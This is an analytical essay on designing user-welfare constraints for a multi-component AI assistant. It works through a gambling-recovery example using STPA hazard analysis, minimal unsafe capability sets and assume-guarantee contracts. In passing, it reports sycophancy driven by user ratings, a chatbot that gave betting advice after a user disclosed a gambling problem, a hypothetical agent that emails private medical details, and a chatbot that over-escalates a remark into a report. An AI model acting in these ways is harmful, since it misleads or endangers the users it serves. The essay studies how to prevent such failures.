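In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same scoring method to real conversations. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their full chat histories. For 5,657 health conversations, the researchers could build a profile from what the user had revealed in earlier chats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then graded the replies with and without the profile.

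Knowing the profile raised the share of high-risk conversations (grade 3 or below) by 13 to 17 percentage points, for example from 29% to 44% in India. About one in four conversations that had passed without the profile became high-risk with it. The increase was largest in fitness coaching, at 26 to 30 points, because exercise advice that suits most people can injure someone with a medical condition.

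The one-point allowance may have affected these grades too, but it cannot explain the 12% to 15% of conversations that lost three points or more. One of the researchers read 128 flagged conversations and found a concrete fault in each, though nobody checked the conversations the judge had passed. The participants were crowdworkers, and this subset of conversations was already riskier than average. The study measured risk rather than health outcomes.

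*HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, found that one in ten replies was potentially problematic or harmful, often because the model did not adequately account for the person's context.

A reviewer who checks the rent-money constraint using only the session will pass the Saturday betting ad. The reviewer needs to know about the recovery, but probably not the rest of a full profile. Reviewers are also more likely to agree on whether a betting ad appeared than on whether a session deserves a 3 or a 4.

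### One session and several months

A single session can show a betting promotion but not dependence or debt, because those develop over months and mostly outside the product. If a user takes out a loan in March and misses a payment in June, the March session log records only that the product displayed a loan.

Even for events that a log does record, a limit per session can permit a lot of harm per person. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's full set of health conversations, roughly one in five was high-risk without any profile, but between 52% and 62% of users had at least one such conversation. The same thing happens at lower rates. If 1% of sessions contain a breach and breaches are independent, someone who uses the assistant 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one:

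```
1 − 0.99^100  ≈  0.63
```

Slower harms are harder to put into a constraint. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists long-term well-being as a major open problem, since researchers would have to define well-being for each context, measure it in a live product and optimise for outcomes months or years away. A practical compromise is to set strict limits on logged events and to check separately, at longer intervals, whether users are being harmed. If more users are falling into debt even though the session limits hold, the team has been limiting the wrong events.

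### Why clicks and ratings are poor substitutes

The clicks and ratings that companies already record may not be good measures of welfare. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that a click is free to the user, whereas a purchase costs money. A recommender that learns only from clicks can therefore fail to account for the price of what it recommends. For example, someone short of rent money may tap on several loan offers out of curiosity, and the recommender would count each tap as a success, however expensive the loan.

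*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* reviews work by Anwar and Hardt, who separate what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests. They show that a recommender can exploit the difference by steering people toward options they engage with heavily but find unsatisfying. For someone recovering from problem gambling, temptation and long-term interest can be directly opposed, and a betting ad is likely to do more harm as the recommender gets better at predicting that they will tap it.

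Protecting users can require giving up very little engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) studies a mathematical model in which a system repeatedly suggests items to one user. The policy that maximises engagement differs from the one that maximises the user's benefit, but a third policy comes close to the best result on both, giving up a tiny amount of engagement to find much better items for the user. The model is deliberately simple, however, and a small loss of engagement could still be expensive where each interaction is worth a lot of money. A betting company, for example, might pay far more for a tap than a bookshop would.

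Users often give satisfaction ratings too early to reflect later harm. A borrower may give five stars to a loan that arrives within the hour, then become distressed when the repayments start. People also reward agreement, which is how thumbs-up ratings may have helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025. Researchers haven't settled on broader measures either. Studies of social media and well-being conflict partly because some measure self-esteem or life satisfaction and others measure civic engagement or user satisfaction, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

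A more suitable measure is regret, which *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* uses to mean what the user lost by following a recommendation. Recommender research more often uses the word for what the platform lost by recommending badly. To estimate the user's regret, a team needs some idea of what would have happened otherwise, which it can get by comparing users who see recommendations with similar users who do not.

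### The paternalism objection

Betting and expensive loans are legal, and adults may reasonably resent a company that decides which legal products are good for them. OpenAI takes this objection seriously in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which OpenAI sees as substituting the model's judgment for the person's. The model may help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made.

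Disagreement about what welfare is strengthens the objection. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. On desire accounts, it goes well when people get what they want, or would want after reflection. On objective-list accounts, health, friendship and some other things are good for people whether or not they want them. Someone who enjoys a weekly £10 bet and can afford it is doing fine on the first two accounts, and a company that blocked the bet would have to rely on a contestable version of the third.

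These accounts differ much less about a person in recovery who loses their rent money on a betting app. That person suffers, acts against their own considered wish to stop, and puts their health and home at risk. So a team can write a constraint limited to narrow, severe harms without settling the philosophical question. The constraint becomes controversial when the team extends it to milder matters, such as how much television someone should watch.

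The case for restraint is much stronger when the recommender promotes gambling unprompted than when a user asks the assistant about it. Refusing to answer a question about betting limits what the user can do. If the recommender doesn't promote a betting app, the user loses only an advertisement and can still search for one.

The hardest case is a person who once asked for protection and now wants an exception. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an example from the Model Spec in which a user who earlier asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The assistant should neither simply place the order, which ignores the earlier request, nor flatly refuse, which takes that request too far. The approved reply asks whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait before deciding.

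A limit that users set for themselves is easier to defend than one a company infers, because they chose it. But the people who most need a limit may never set one. Companies already impose protections on teenagers by default. The teen version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026, tightens restrictions on content about self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that OpenAI could therefore make the product less harmful for adults too but chooses not to. Adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves, which is a reason to offer them these protections as a setting rather than withhold them.

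### What developers have already promised

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which it introduces in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them, minimising harm and acting with care, come close to a duty of care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

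The Spec also usefully settles what may override a rule by giving each principle one of five levels of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override a principle at the highest level. An explicit request from the user can switch off a principle at the "User" level, and context alone can displace a "Guideline". 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI wants to keep as many instructions as possible at the Guideline level to avoid being overprotective.

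*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German article, summarizes the new Spec's guidance on memory. A model should weigh the benefit of using remembered context against risks such as the memory being out of date, rather than use it just because it is available. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and it should not save a one-off request as a lasting preference. A model that followed this guidance would be less likely to treat "follows betting odds" as a current interest. But the guidance applies only to the model, so it would not restore a record that a separate memory store had already deleted.

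Recommendation is mostly outside the Spec's scope. The Spec describes the behaviour of GPT models, and ChatGPT's ads come from separate systems with their own policies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* comes closest to a promise about the whole product. It explains that the Spec also contains public commitments about training intent and deployment, including one to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Without a threshold, a user group or a period, it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken this commitment.

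Other developer documents have a similar focus. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing the principles a model should follow, how it should rank them, which topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A company could provide all these descriptions without mentioning its recommender.

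A written duty does not guarantee the behaviour either. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the current version. A model can also get better at following its developer's document without giving safer advice to users. On OpenAI's own tests, compliance with an earlier version of the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Yet among the donated health conversations, the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period of use, and they suggest that newer models may simply refuse less.

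### The constraint rewritten

A fuller version for the invented product could read as follows. The particular numbers are illustrative.

1. A user is at risk if, in the past two years, they have told the product that they have a gambling problem or are recovering from one, or if they have switched on a limit on gambling or borrowing.
2. A session is in breach if any reply, retrieved page, recommended item or advertisement in it recommends, promotes or links to a gambling product, or to credit costing more than 36% a year, that the user did not ask about in that session. Mentioning such a product only to warn against it is not a breach. If the user did ask about such credit, a reply that omits its total cost is a breach.
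3. In any month, fewer than 1 in 100 sessions of at-risk users may be in breach.
4. In any 90 days, fewer than 1 in 20 at-risk users may have two or more sessions in breach.
5. Every six months, the company asks consenting at-risk users about gambling losses and new debts. It compares those who receive recommendations with a randomly chosen group who do not. If problems are more than two percentage points more common among those who receive them, the company stops recommending products to at-risk users until it has found and fixed the cause.
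6. Two people who know about the user's disclosure or chosen limit judge a random sample of sessions, and a third settles disagreements. An AI judge may pick out further sessions for them to read but may not clear a session.
7. The user can switch the protection off, with effect after 24 hours. No advertiser, revenue target or component's own rule can override it.

The third clause keeps the original limit. The fourth is new, and as a probability it is:

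```
P( two or more sessions in breach in 90 days | user is at risk )  < 0.05
```

The fourth clause is meant to catch breaches that fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose each at-risk user has 30 sessions in 90 days. If 1% of sessions, chosen at random, contain a breach, about 3.6% of users have two or more breaches, and the product passes. Suppose instead that the same number of breaches all fall on a tenth of the users, perhaps because each tap on a betting ad leads to more breaches. Those users face a 10% chance of a breach per session, and 82% of them have two or more. That is 8.2% of all at-risk users, so the product fails the fourth clause even though its overall breach rate is still 1% of sessions.

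Under these rules, the betting app breaches the constraint in the rent-money session and on the Saturday afternoon. A reply that suggests a high-cost loan to someone who asked only how to raise money also breaches it. If the user asks which payday lender is cheapest, the assistant may answer, provided it gives the total cost. Reviewers will still disagree about borderline products such as fantasy football with cash prizes, so the team would need to keep a list of what counts as gambling.

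The first clause is the hardest to apply because it depends on a disclosure that the memory store deletes. The product could instead keep an at-risk flag, a minimal signal that the user needs a particular protection, without the history behind it. For this user, the flag might be just "no gambling or high-cost credit promotions". A person who has never mentioned a gambling problem or set a limit would have no flag, so only a limit on every user would protect them.

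## Mapping the pipeline and finding dangerous combinations

An at-risk flag protects the user only if it reaches every component that could cause a breach. To find those components, the team maps each data flow in the pipeline and each loop in which an output later becomes an input. The map also records who owns each component and what that owner can see. The team then searches the map for combinations of components that permit a breach.

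### Data flows and their owners

Suppose the invented product rents its language model from an outside company, while separate teams run the memory store, the retriever and the recommender. Its map might begin like this:

| Data | Route | Who has a record of it |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | User → all four components | All four owners |
| Past mention of recovery | User → memory store, which deleted it | Nobody |
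| Stored facts | Memory store → language model, recommender | Memory team |
| Retrieved pages | Retriever → language model | Retrieval team |
| Reply | Language model → user, memory store, recommender | Model supplier |
| Advertisement | Recommender → user | Recommender team |
| Taps | User → click history → recommender | Recommender team |

The second row is easy to forget because its data no longer passes to any other component. The memory team knows that its rule deletes health data, but it never sees an advertisement. Although the recommender team sees every advertisement and tap, it cannot tell when a deleted record would have ruled out an advertisement. The map also needs to mark two loops, one in which replies return as memories and one in which taps change later rankings.

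Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to describe how effects build up as data passes between components. They examine both the components, whose effects can reinforce or cancel one another, and the organisations that control them. They argue that existing audits tend to miss these effects. Audits of a model leave out the rest of the product, and audits of a finished application may detect a harm without showing which combination produced it.

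Such a map is hard to keep accurate because some paths are used only under certain conditions, and an AI agent may choose its tools while it runs. For example, a moderation service's result can determine which program handles a message next. Using an open-weight model solves only part of the problem, since anyone can inspect the model's internals but the programs around it can remain hidden.

Neumann and Singh's workplace chatbot, which turns a passing remark about stress into a formal report, shows why the team should also look for excessive protection. Once a bought-in service classifies the employee's messages as a crisis, the system sends an intervention plan to the company's server and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply. Each component works as intended, but the supplier of the classifier may never learn that a positive result triggers a report, and whoever reads the report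 may not see the one sentence that prompted it.

The example is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a flag can be dangerous if the wrong party sees it. A lender or an employer who saw "no gambling or high-cost credit promotions" could easily guess the reason for it.

### The four steps of STPA

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find failures that are not caused by a broken part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose that pilots feel as an aircraft stops, so they braked longer and harder than they needed to. The pilots lacked feedback, much as the recommender in the rent-money example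 has no sign that the user has recovered.

The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is the loss of anything that stakeholders value and are not willing to give up. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, and it should be something the designers can at least partly control. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. Likewise, the product's designers cannot control whether a landlord is patient, but they can control what the product promotes. For the rent-money example, the list might be:

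```
L-1  The user loses money needed for rent or other essentials
L-2  The user relapses into problem gambling
L-3  Other people learn of the user's recovery without permission
L-4  The user loses access to lawful help, information or choices

H-1  The product promotes gambling or high-cost credit to an
     at-risk user who did not ask about it                     [L-1, L-2]
H-2  The product reveals the recovery to someone who has no
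     need to know of it                                        [L-3]
H-3  The product withholds something lawful that the user
     asked for                                                 [L-4]
```

"The memory store deletes the recovery" is a cause, so it does not belong on this list. According to the *STPA Handbook*, naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook other causes.

In the second step, the team draws a control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, by which actions, and with what feedback. The team assigns each controller its responsibilities, then works out what information it needs to carry them out and what feedback would supply that information. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must be able to detect one, which it can do from the wheel speeds. The recommender has to block gambling promotions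 for at-risk users, so it needs to identify them, and taps on advertisements don't provide enough information to do that. The team can therefore arrive at the at-risk flag by working out what information the recommender needs, without first guessing that the memory store's privacy rule is to blame.

The third step looks for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which look like this for "block gambling promotions":

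| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The recommender does not block them while the user is at risk | H-1 |
| Harmful when taken | The block also hides a gambling support service that the user asked for | H-3 |
| Badly timed | The block arrives after the recommender has filled the page | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The block ends with the conversation, or continues after the user has switched it off and the 24 hours have passed | H-1, H-3 |

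Each entry becomes a requirement when reversed. The first row, for example, becomes the requirement that the recommender block gambling promotions for as long as the user is at risk. Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete, but this applies only to the ways an action can go wrong. The team still has to think of the circumstances, and it could easily consider a user who asks for rent money but miss one who is bored on a Saturday.

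Finally, the team writes scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might occur. Often the controller's information is wrong. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft has just landed and its wheel speed momentarily reads zero while the anti-skid system is working. The brake controller wrongly registers that the aircraft has stopped, and does not brake. A recommender could make a similar mistake by treating a user with no record of a gambling problem as a user with no gambling problem.

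A controller may also receive the information it needs and fail to use it, as when chatbots gave betting advice a few lines after a user had mentioned a gambling problem. Or it may take the right action but the action may not work, as when the recommender blocks the betting app but an older copy of the page still displays it. The *STPA Handbook* advises writing out the whole sequence of events instead of listing single factors, because a list hides how they combine.

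STPA suits learned components in that the analysis doesn't depend on a controller's instructions having the intended effect. A system prompt that tells the language model not to recommend gambling counts as a control action, and the team still has to consider what happens if the model recommends it anyway. Finding out why the model did so is harder than diagnosing a brake controller, because a neural network has no written rules for an engineer to read.

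STPA is also a worst-case analysis and does not estimate probabilities. The rewritten constraint allows breaches in fewer than 1 in 100 sessions of at-risk users. The team can use STPA to identify what would count as a breach, but not to determine whether the product stays below that limit.

### STPA applied to AI and recommenders

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published example to the rent-money case. A hypothetical calendar assistant can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the appointment. Reading the calendar, moving a meeting and sending an email are all ordinary actions, and no attacker is involved.

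Doshi and colleagues identify losses by asking what each person values and taking the opposite. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so a delay is also a loss. Notification emails must therefore leave out private details that the user has not agreed to share, and every attendee must hear of a change promptly. An assistant that never sent an email would meet the first requirement but fail the second. They then make the first requirement precise enough for a program to check. Event details must be kept private from people who are not attending, and anything derived from those details is at least as private. In the rent-money example, that rule would also cover the at-risk flag, since the product derives it from the user's recovery.

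They chose a calendar assistant because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope. A personal assistant has a very wide scope, which is a good reason to start from a few narrow hazards, as the rent-money list does, rather than try to analyze everything that might go wrong in a chat.

Recommenders add a complication because the user's behaviour is part of the feedback loop. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* examines how people react to recommendations and links well-known recommender failures to flaws in how the system handles those reactions. A master's thesis from Delft, *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem* (2025), applies STPA to the loss of user autonomy. The losses it considers include time and the capacity to focus, which an engineer looking only for injuries or damaged property would miss. *From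 Silos to Systems* (2024) presents a guideline for using STPA on AI and notes that the method can cover harms beyond death, damage and pollution because it starts from whatever stakeholders value.

The people who draw the map may not know what those values are. An STPA study of US laboratory data, listed among MIT's reports, drew on interviews with fifty people from government agencies, laboratories, healthcare organisations and industry. It identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causal scenarios, and concluded that the persistent problems arose between components rather than within them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) had participants map public-sector algorithms and used their input in a full STPA. In its example, an opaque algorithm causes different problems for the caseworker who uses it, the citizen it affects and the ombudsman who has to investigate it. For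 the rent-money product, the team should ask people in recovery from gambling, who will probably know of triggers that engineers would not think of.

This analysis takes a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, rather than doubt about the method's value, as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. It proposes a language-model tool to do part of the analysis, then applies STPA to that tool. The hazards it finds include unlogged model calls and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also uses language models to support the analysis, and repeats the process whenever the control structure changes. This is necessary because a new safeguard can itself be hazardous. In one of the paper's examples, a check on a model's output suppresses correct answers.

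### How safe sets combine into an unsafe one

STPA leaves the team with a list of conditions that lead to breaches. A long list is difficult to check by eye, because one rule's result can be another rule's condition. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a way to search it by computer. Spera describes a system as a set of capabilities, meaning things it has or can do, together with rules of the form "if all of these are present, then those become available". Here "capability" can include facts about the session. For an at-risk user with no flag, suppose there are two rules:

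```
rule 1:  betting interest recalled + money urgently needed
             →  betting app ranked first
rule 2:  betting app ranked first + promotion slot available
             →  betting app promoted   (breach)
```

To find out what a starting set A can lead to, the procedure applies the rules until nothing new appears. The result is the closure of A, written cl(A):

```
C(0)    =  A
C(i+1)  =  C(i) plus the results of every rule whose
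           conditions are all in C(i)
cl(A)   =  the set at which this stops growing
```

A starting set is safe if its closure contains no breach. With the rules above, these are the results:

| Starting set | What the rules add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Betting interest, urgent need | App ranked first | Safe |
| Betting interest, promotion slot | Nothing | Safe |
| Urgent need, promotion slot | Nothing | Safe |
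| All three | App ranked first, then promoted | Breach |

Spera proves that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe one, using only three capabilities and one rule. If *u* and *v* together produce a forbidden capability *f*, then a set containing only *u* or only *v* is safe, but the set containing both is not. In the rent-money example, a page that combines the betting interest with the urgent need is safe until someone adds a promotion slot.

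Combining two safe sets of capabilities cannot cause a breach if every rule has a single condition. Any breach would then trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability, and the set containing that capability would already have been unsafe. A pipeline diagram therefore misses the danger if each arrow between components means "this alone is enough for that". The diagram has to show which conditions have an effect only in combination.

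### Minimal unsafe sets

In the example, the three starting capabilities form a minimal unsafe set, because together they permit a breach and removing any one of them prevents it. Adding capabilities never makes an unsafe set safe in this model, so a combination is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one minimal unsafe set. With a complete list of these sets, the team can identify every combination to avoid. To prevent the breach, it has to remove one member of each set. It could stop recalling the betting interest or drop the promotion slot, but it cannot remove the user's need for money.

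The same method helps when a team wants to add a feature, because Spera's framework identifies the rules that have only one condition unmet. On a page without a promotion slot, the second rule lacks only that slot once the betting interest and the urgent need are both present. A developer who proposes adding a slot there can see the problem before writing any code.

Computing one closure is fast. The program keeps a count of each rule's unmet conditions, subtracts one when a condition is met, and fires the rule when the count reaches zero. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules of at most *k* conditions each, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. For 200 capabilities and 500 rules of up to four conditions, that is roughly 2,200 elementary steps.

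Spera also states that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast method for it. This appears to be a mistake, because a program can check by computing the closure of the whole set, then the closure with each member removed in turn. For the three capabilities in the example, it needs four closures.

Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take too long because there may be too many of them. If a breach needs 20 conditions and either of two components can supply each one, there are 2^20, or about a million, minimal unsafe sets. A team with a large map may have to check only the combinations it plans to deploy.

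The three-capability proof shows that adding a capability to a larger set can open up more than adding it to a smaller one, which contradicts Spera's claim that capabilities have diminishing returns. Adding *v* to an empty set gives one new capability, *v* itself, but adding it to a set that already contains *u* gives two, *v* and the forbidden *f*. A team therefore can't assume that its tenth new feature is less risky than its first.

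### How common joint rules are, and what the model leaves out

Spera analysed 900 records of AI agents' multi-step tasks from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, to find out how often real tasks have joint conditions. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed several earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

Joint conditions are common enough that a map should include them. The figure does not mean that 42.6% of the tasks were dangerous, because these are ordinary dependencies, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check. An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a tenth of the records by hand agreed well with each other, but Spera acknowledges that the rule could still overcount or undercount. A planned repeat on two more collections had not yet produced results.

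For the rent-money product, the most serious limit of the closure procedure is that it cannot discover rules the team doesn't already know. The two rules above say that the app ranks first only when the user needs money. But on the Saturday afternoon, the user asks for something to do, and recalling the betting interest is enough for the recommender to offer the betting app. Once the team adds a rule for this case, the betting interest and the promotion slot form a minimal unsafe set by themselves, so the set of three is no longer minimal. STPA had a better chance of finding the missing rule, because the unsafe action in its table is a failure to block promotions while the user is at risk, whether or not they need money.

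Capabilities also never lapse in this model. Once "money urgently needed" is present, it stays present even after the user has paid the rent, so the team can get warnings about combinations that no longer exist. For the same reason, adding something never makes a set safer, so the team cannot represent the at-risk flag as an addition. It has to list "no at-risk flag" as a condition of the second rule and leave that condition out for users who have the flag.

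The rules are also all-or-nothing, whereas a learned recommender might rank the betting app first in 3% of such sessions. Spera leaves rules that fire with some probability to future research. Until someone measures those probabilities, the team can use a minimal unsafe set to decide where to look, but not to estimate how often a breach will occur.

Doshi and colleagues handle the order of events better. They modeled their calendar assistant in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, and a program tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no safety rules, but none once the rules were added. Harmless sequences remained possible, including moving the meeting and notifying everyone. This shows that the rules work in the model, but not that a real assistant would label private data correctly. The researchers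 were still planning their program for enforcing the rules.

Spera acknowledges that the basic mathematics is old. The closure procedure is a form of logical inference that van Emden and Kowalski analysed in 1976, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions. Spera concludes that a company that checks components separately and then combines them has no formal guarantee about the whole. This is true if the checks don't account for the other components, but not if each check includes explicit assumptions about the component's surroundings, as in an assume-guarantee contract.

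### Who is responsible for a combination

A map may show that a breach needs the memory store, the recommender and the page design together, so each of the three teams can say that its own part was harmless. In a 2025 report for MIT, Thomas, Kim and colleagues applied STPA to health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and found a similar gap. The seven recurring weaknesses they identified included clinical rules with no owner and feedback that staff received late or did not use. For the rent-money product, the simplest precaution is to put one named person in charge of each minimal unsafe set, with the authority to make any team involved change its component.

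Dividing the blame afterwards may not work. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, study groups of people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. They set four conditions for assigning responsibility to individual parties:

- No party is responsible for an outcome it did not help to cause.
- No party's share exceeds what it could have foreseen.
- At least one party has a share that is more than trivial.
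- The shares add up to the whole.

They prove that no assignment can meet all four once every AI agent acts independently enough of human beliefs and approval. As a rough illustration, suppose the memory team could have foreseen 20% of a harm, the recommender team 30% and the model supplier 20%. Their shares of responsibility can then total at most 70%, and nobody is responsible for the remaining 30%.

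The theorem holds within a formal model, which Tibebu and Shemtaga tested on 3,000 computer-generated groups. It is unclear whether a recommender that ranks advertisements would count as independent enough. The law does not have to adopt their conditions, and they point out that courts can already hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that nobody can divide between them.

Regulators have started to look beyond single pieces of content. The position statement from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), covers the overall design of recommender systems and discusses a duty of care that the government has committed to introducing. In Europe, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to deal with "systemic risks". DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) argues for enforcing the DSA more ambitiously against recommenders, with support from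 the law's coming revision and a new Digital Fairness Act.

The campaign groups Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech call on platforms to disclose the general architecture of their algorithms and each module's inputs, training data and measure of success. This would give regulators something close to the map described here. With that information about the invented product, an auditor could see that the recommender receives stored facts and learns from clicks.

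But even an auditor with full access to the recommender would not see the deletion in the memory store, which might belong to a different company. So the combination may still be unlawful even if each supplier complies with the law. Before launch, the company should get legal advice on who would be responsible for such a breach under the DSA or California's law on companion chatbots. The advice will be more useful if the lawyers have the map, because they need to know which company deleted the record, which one chose the advertisement and which one presented both to the user.

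## Dividing the constraint into component contracts

In the rent-money example, no team breaks its own rule, because none of the rules covers what the other components do. An assume-guarantee contract fills this gap by stating what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees when that assumption holds. A team can then check whether one component provides what another relies on.

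The theory comes largely from industries that assemble cars and aircraft from parts made by different suppliers. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) argues that such projects often fail because nobody fully described to the supplier the conditions in which its part must work. In a 2008 survey cited there, the automotive sector reported delays more often in integration and testing (63%) than in any other design task. The invented product is in a similar position because it uses a language model rented from an outside company that never sees the advertisements.

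### What a contract requires

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define contracts in terms of runs. A run is a complete record of what happens at a component's inputs and outputs over time, and a component M is the set of runs it can produce. A contract is a pair of such sets:

```
C = (A, G)       A = the runs in which the assumption holds
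                 G = the runs in which the guarantee holds

M satisfies C    if    M ∩ A ⊆ G
```

A contract requires a component's guarantee to hold whenever its assumption holds. Suppose the recommender may assume that it receives a warning about every at-risk user, and it guarantees that users with a warning see no betting ads. If the warnings never arrive, the assumption fails, so the recommender could show an at-risk user 20 betting ads and still satisfy its contract.

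Benveniste and colleagues make this exception explicit by rewriting every guarantee as "G, or the assumption fails" (G ∪ ¬A). This leaves the component's obligations unchanged and simplifies the formulas for combining contracts.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

```
(A1, G1) refines (A2, G2)    if    A1 ⊇ A2  and  G1 ⊆ G2
```

A recommender that hides betting ads from everyone needs no warnings, so its contract refines the one above. The company could swap it in without changes from any other team, though it would lose the revenue from those ads. The 2007 report calls this relation "dominance" and proves that a component that satisfies the stronger contract also satisfies the weaker one.

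### Composing contracts

When two components work together, their contracts compose as follows:

```
G  =  G1 ∩ G2
A  =  (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)
```

When two components are combined, both guarantees apply. The combined assumption, A, can be weaker than the two original assumptions together, because each component is part of the other's environment and may provide what the other requires. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, describe A as the largest set of runs in which each component's guarantee ensures that the other's assumption holds.

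If each component satisfies its own contract, the connected pair satisfies the composed contract. Teams can therefore work separately, without reading each other's code. But the composed contract may be weaker than what the company needs, so someone also has to show that it refines the contract for the whole product:

```
C_memory ∥ C_retriever ∥ C_model ∥ C_recommender   refines   C_product
```

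The central obligation is to check that the component contracts together imply the user-welfare constraint. It is easy to overlook because no component team is responsible for it. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) describes a company that builds one part itself and orders another from a supplier. If both parts meet their contracts, the company knows that the assembled system meets its specification, but only if it has already checked that the two contracts together imply that specification.

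### Four contracts that do not fit together

Turning the four original rules into contracts means writing down assumptions that the teams had left unstated:

| Component | May assume | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Nothing about what users type | Keeps and passes on no health data |
| Retriever | The query reflects what the user wants | Returns relevant pages on lawful options |
| Language model | The memories and pages suit this user | Replies accurately and kindly |
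| Recommender | It receives a warning about any gambling risk | Promotes no gambling or high-cost credit to users with a warning |

One gap is already visible. The language model relies on pages that suit the user, but the retriever guarantees only that they are relevant and lawful, so a page about costly loans can get through. The gap between the memory store and the recommender is more serious. For gambling ads, it looks like this:

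```
r = the user disclosed a gambling problem in an earlier session
k = a warning about it reaches the recommender
p = the product promotes gambling to this user

memory store    assumes  nothing          guarantees   not k
recommender     assumes  if r, then k     guarantees   if k, then not p
product         assumes  nothing          must ensure  if r, then not p
```

On the Saturday afternoon, r is true, k is false and p is true. The memory store meets its guarantee because no warning gets out. The recommender's assumption fails, so its contract requires nothing. Both components satisfy their contracts, yet the product breaches the constraint. This one run shows that the contracts do not imply the constraint.

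Under the composition formula, the composed assumption for these two contracts is "not r, or k". The memory store guarantees that k is false, so the assumption holds only if r is false. The two components are therefore compatible only in a product that has no at-risk users.

An obvious response is to give the memory store a welfare contract alongside its privacy contract. When two contracts apply to the same component, they combine by a different formula:

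```
A  =  A1 ∪ A2
G  =  G1 ∩ G2
```

The component must now meet both guarantees. For a user who has disclosed a gambling problem, the privacy contract forbids a warning and the welfare contract requires one, so the component has no permitted behaviour. Benveniste and colleagues call such a contract inconsistent. In their example, two contracts together rule out every response to an input. The memory store cannot prevent such inputs, because it does not control what users type.

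Finding the clash this way requires no working software. Benveniste and colleagues' 2018 monograph describes this as a main benefit of contracts, because companies otherwise tend to discover such incompatibilities when they put the parts together.

### Repairing the clash with an at-risk flag

The fix is to relax the privacy guarantee just enough to pass on a warning. When a user mentions a gambling problem, the product asks whether to stop promoting gambling and high-cost credit to them. If they agree, the memory store saves an at-risk flag with the name of the protection and a two-year expiry date. It then deletes the disclosure, along with facts such as "follows betting odds". Components may use the flag only to withhold promotions, never to rank, price or target anything.

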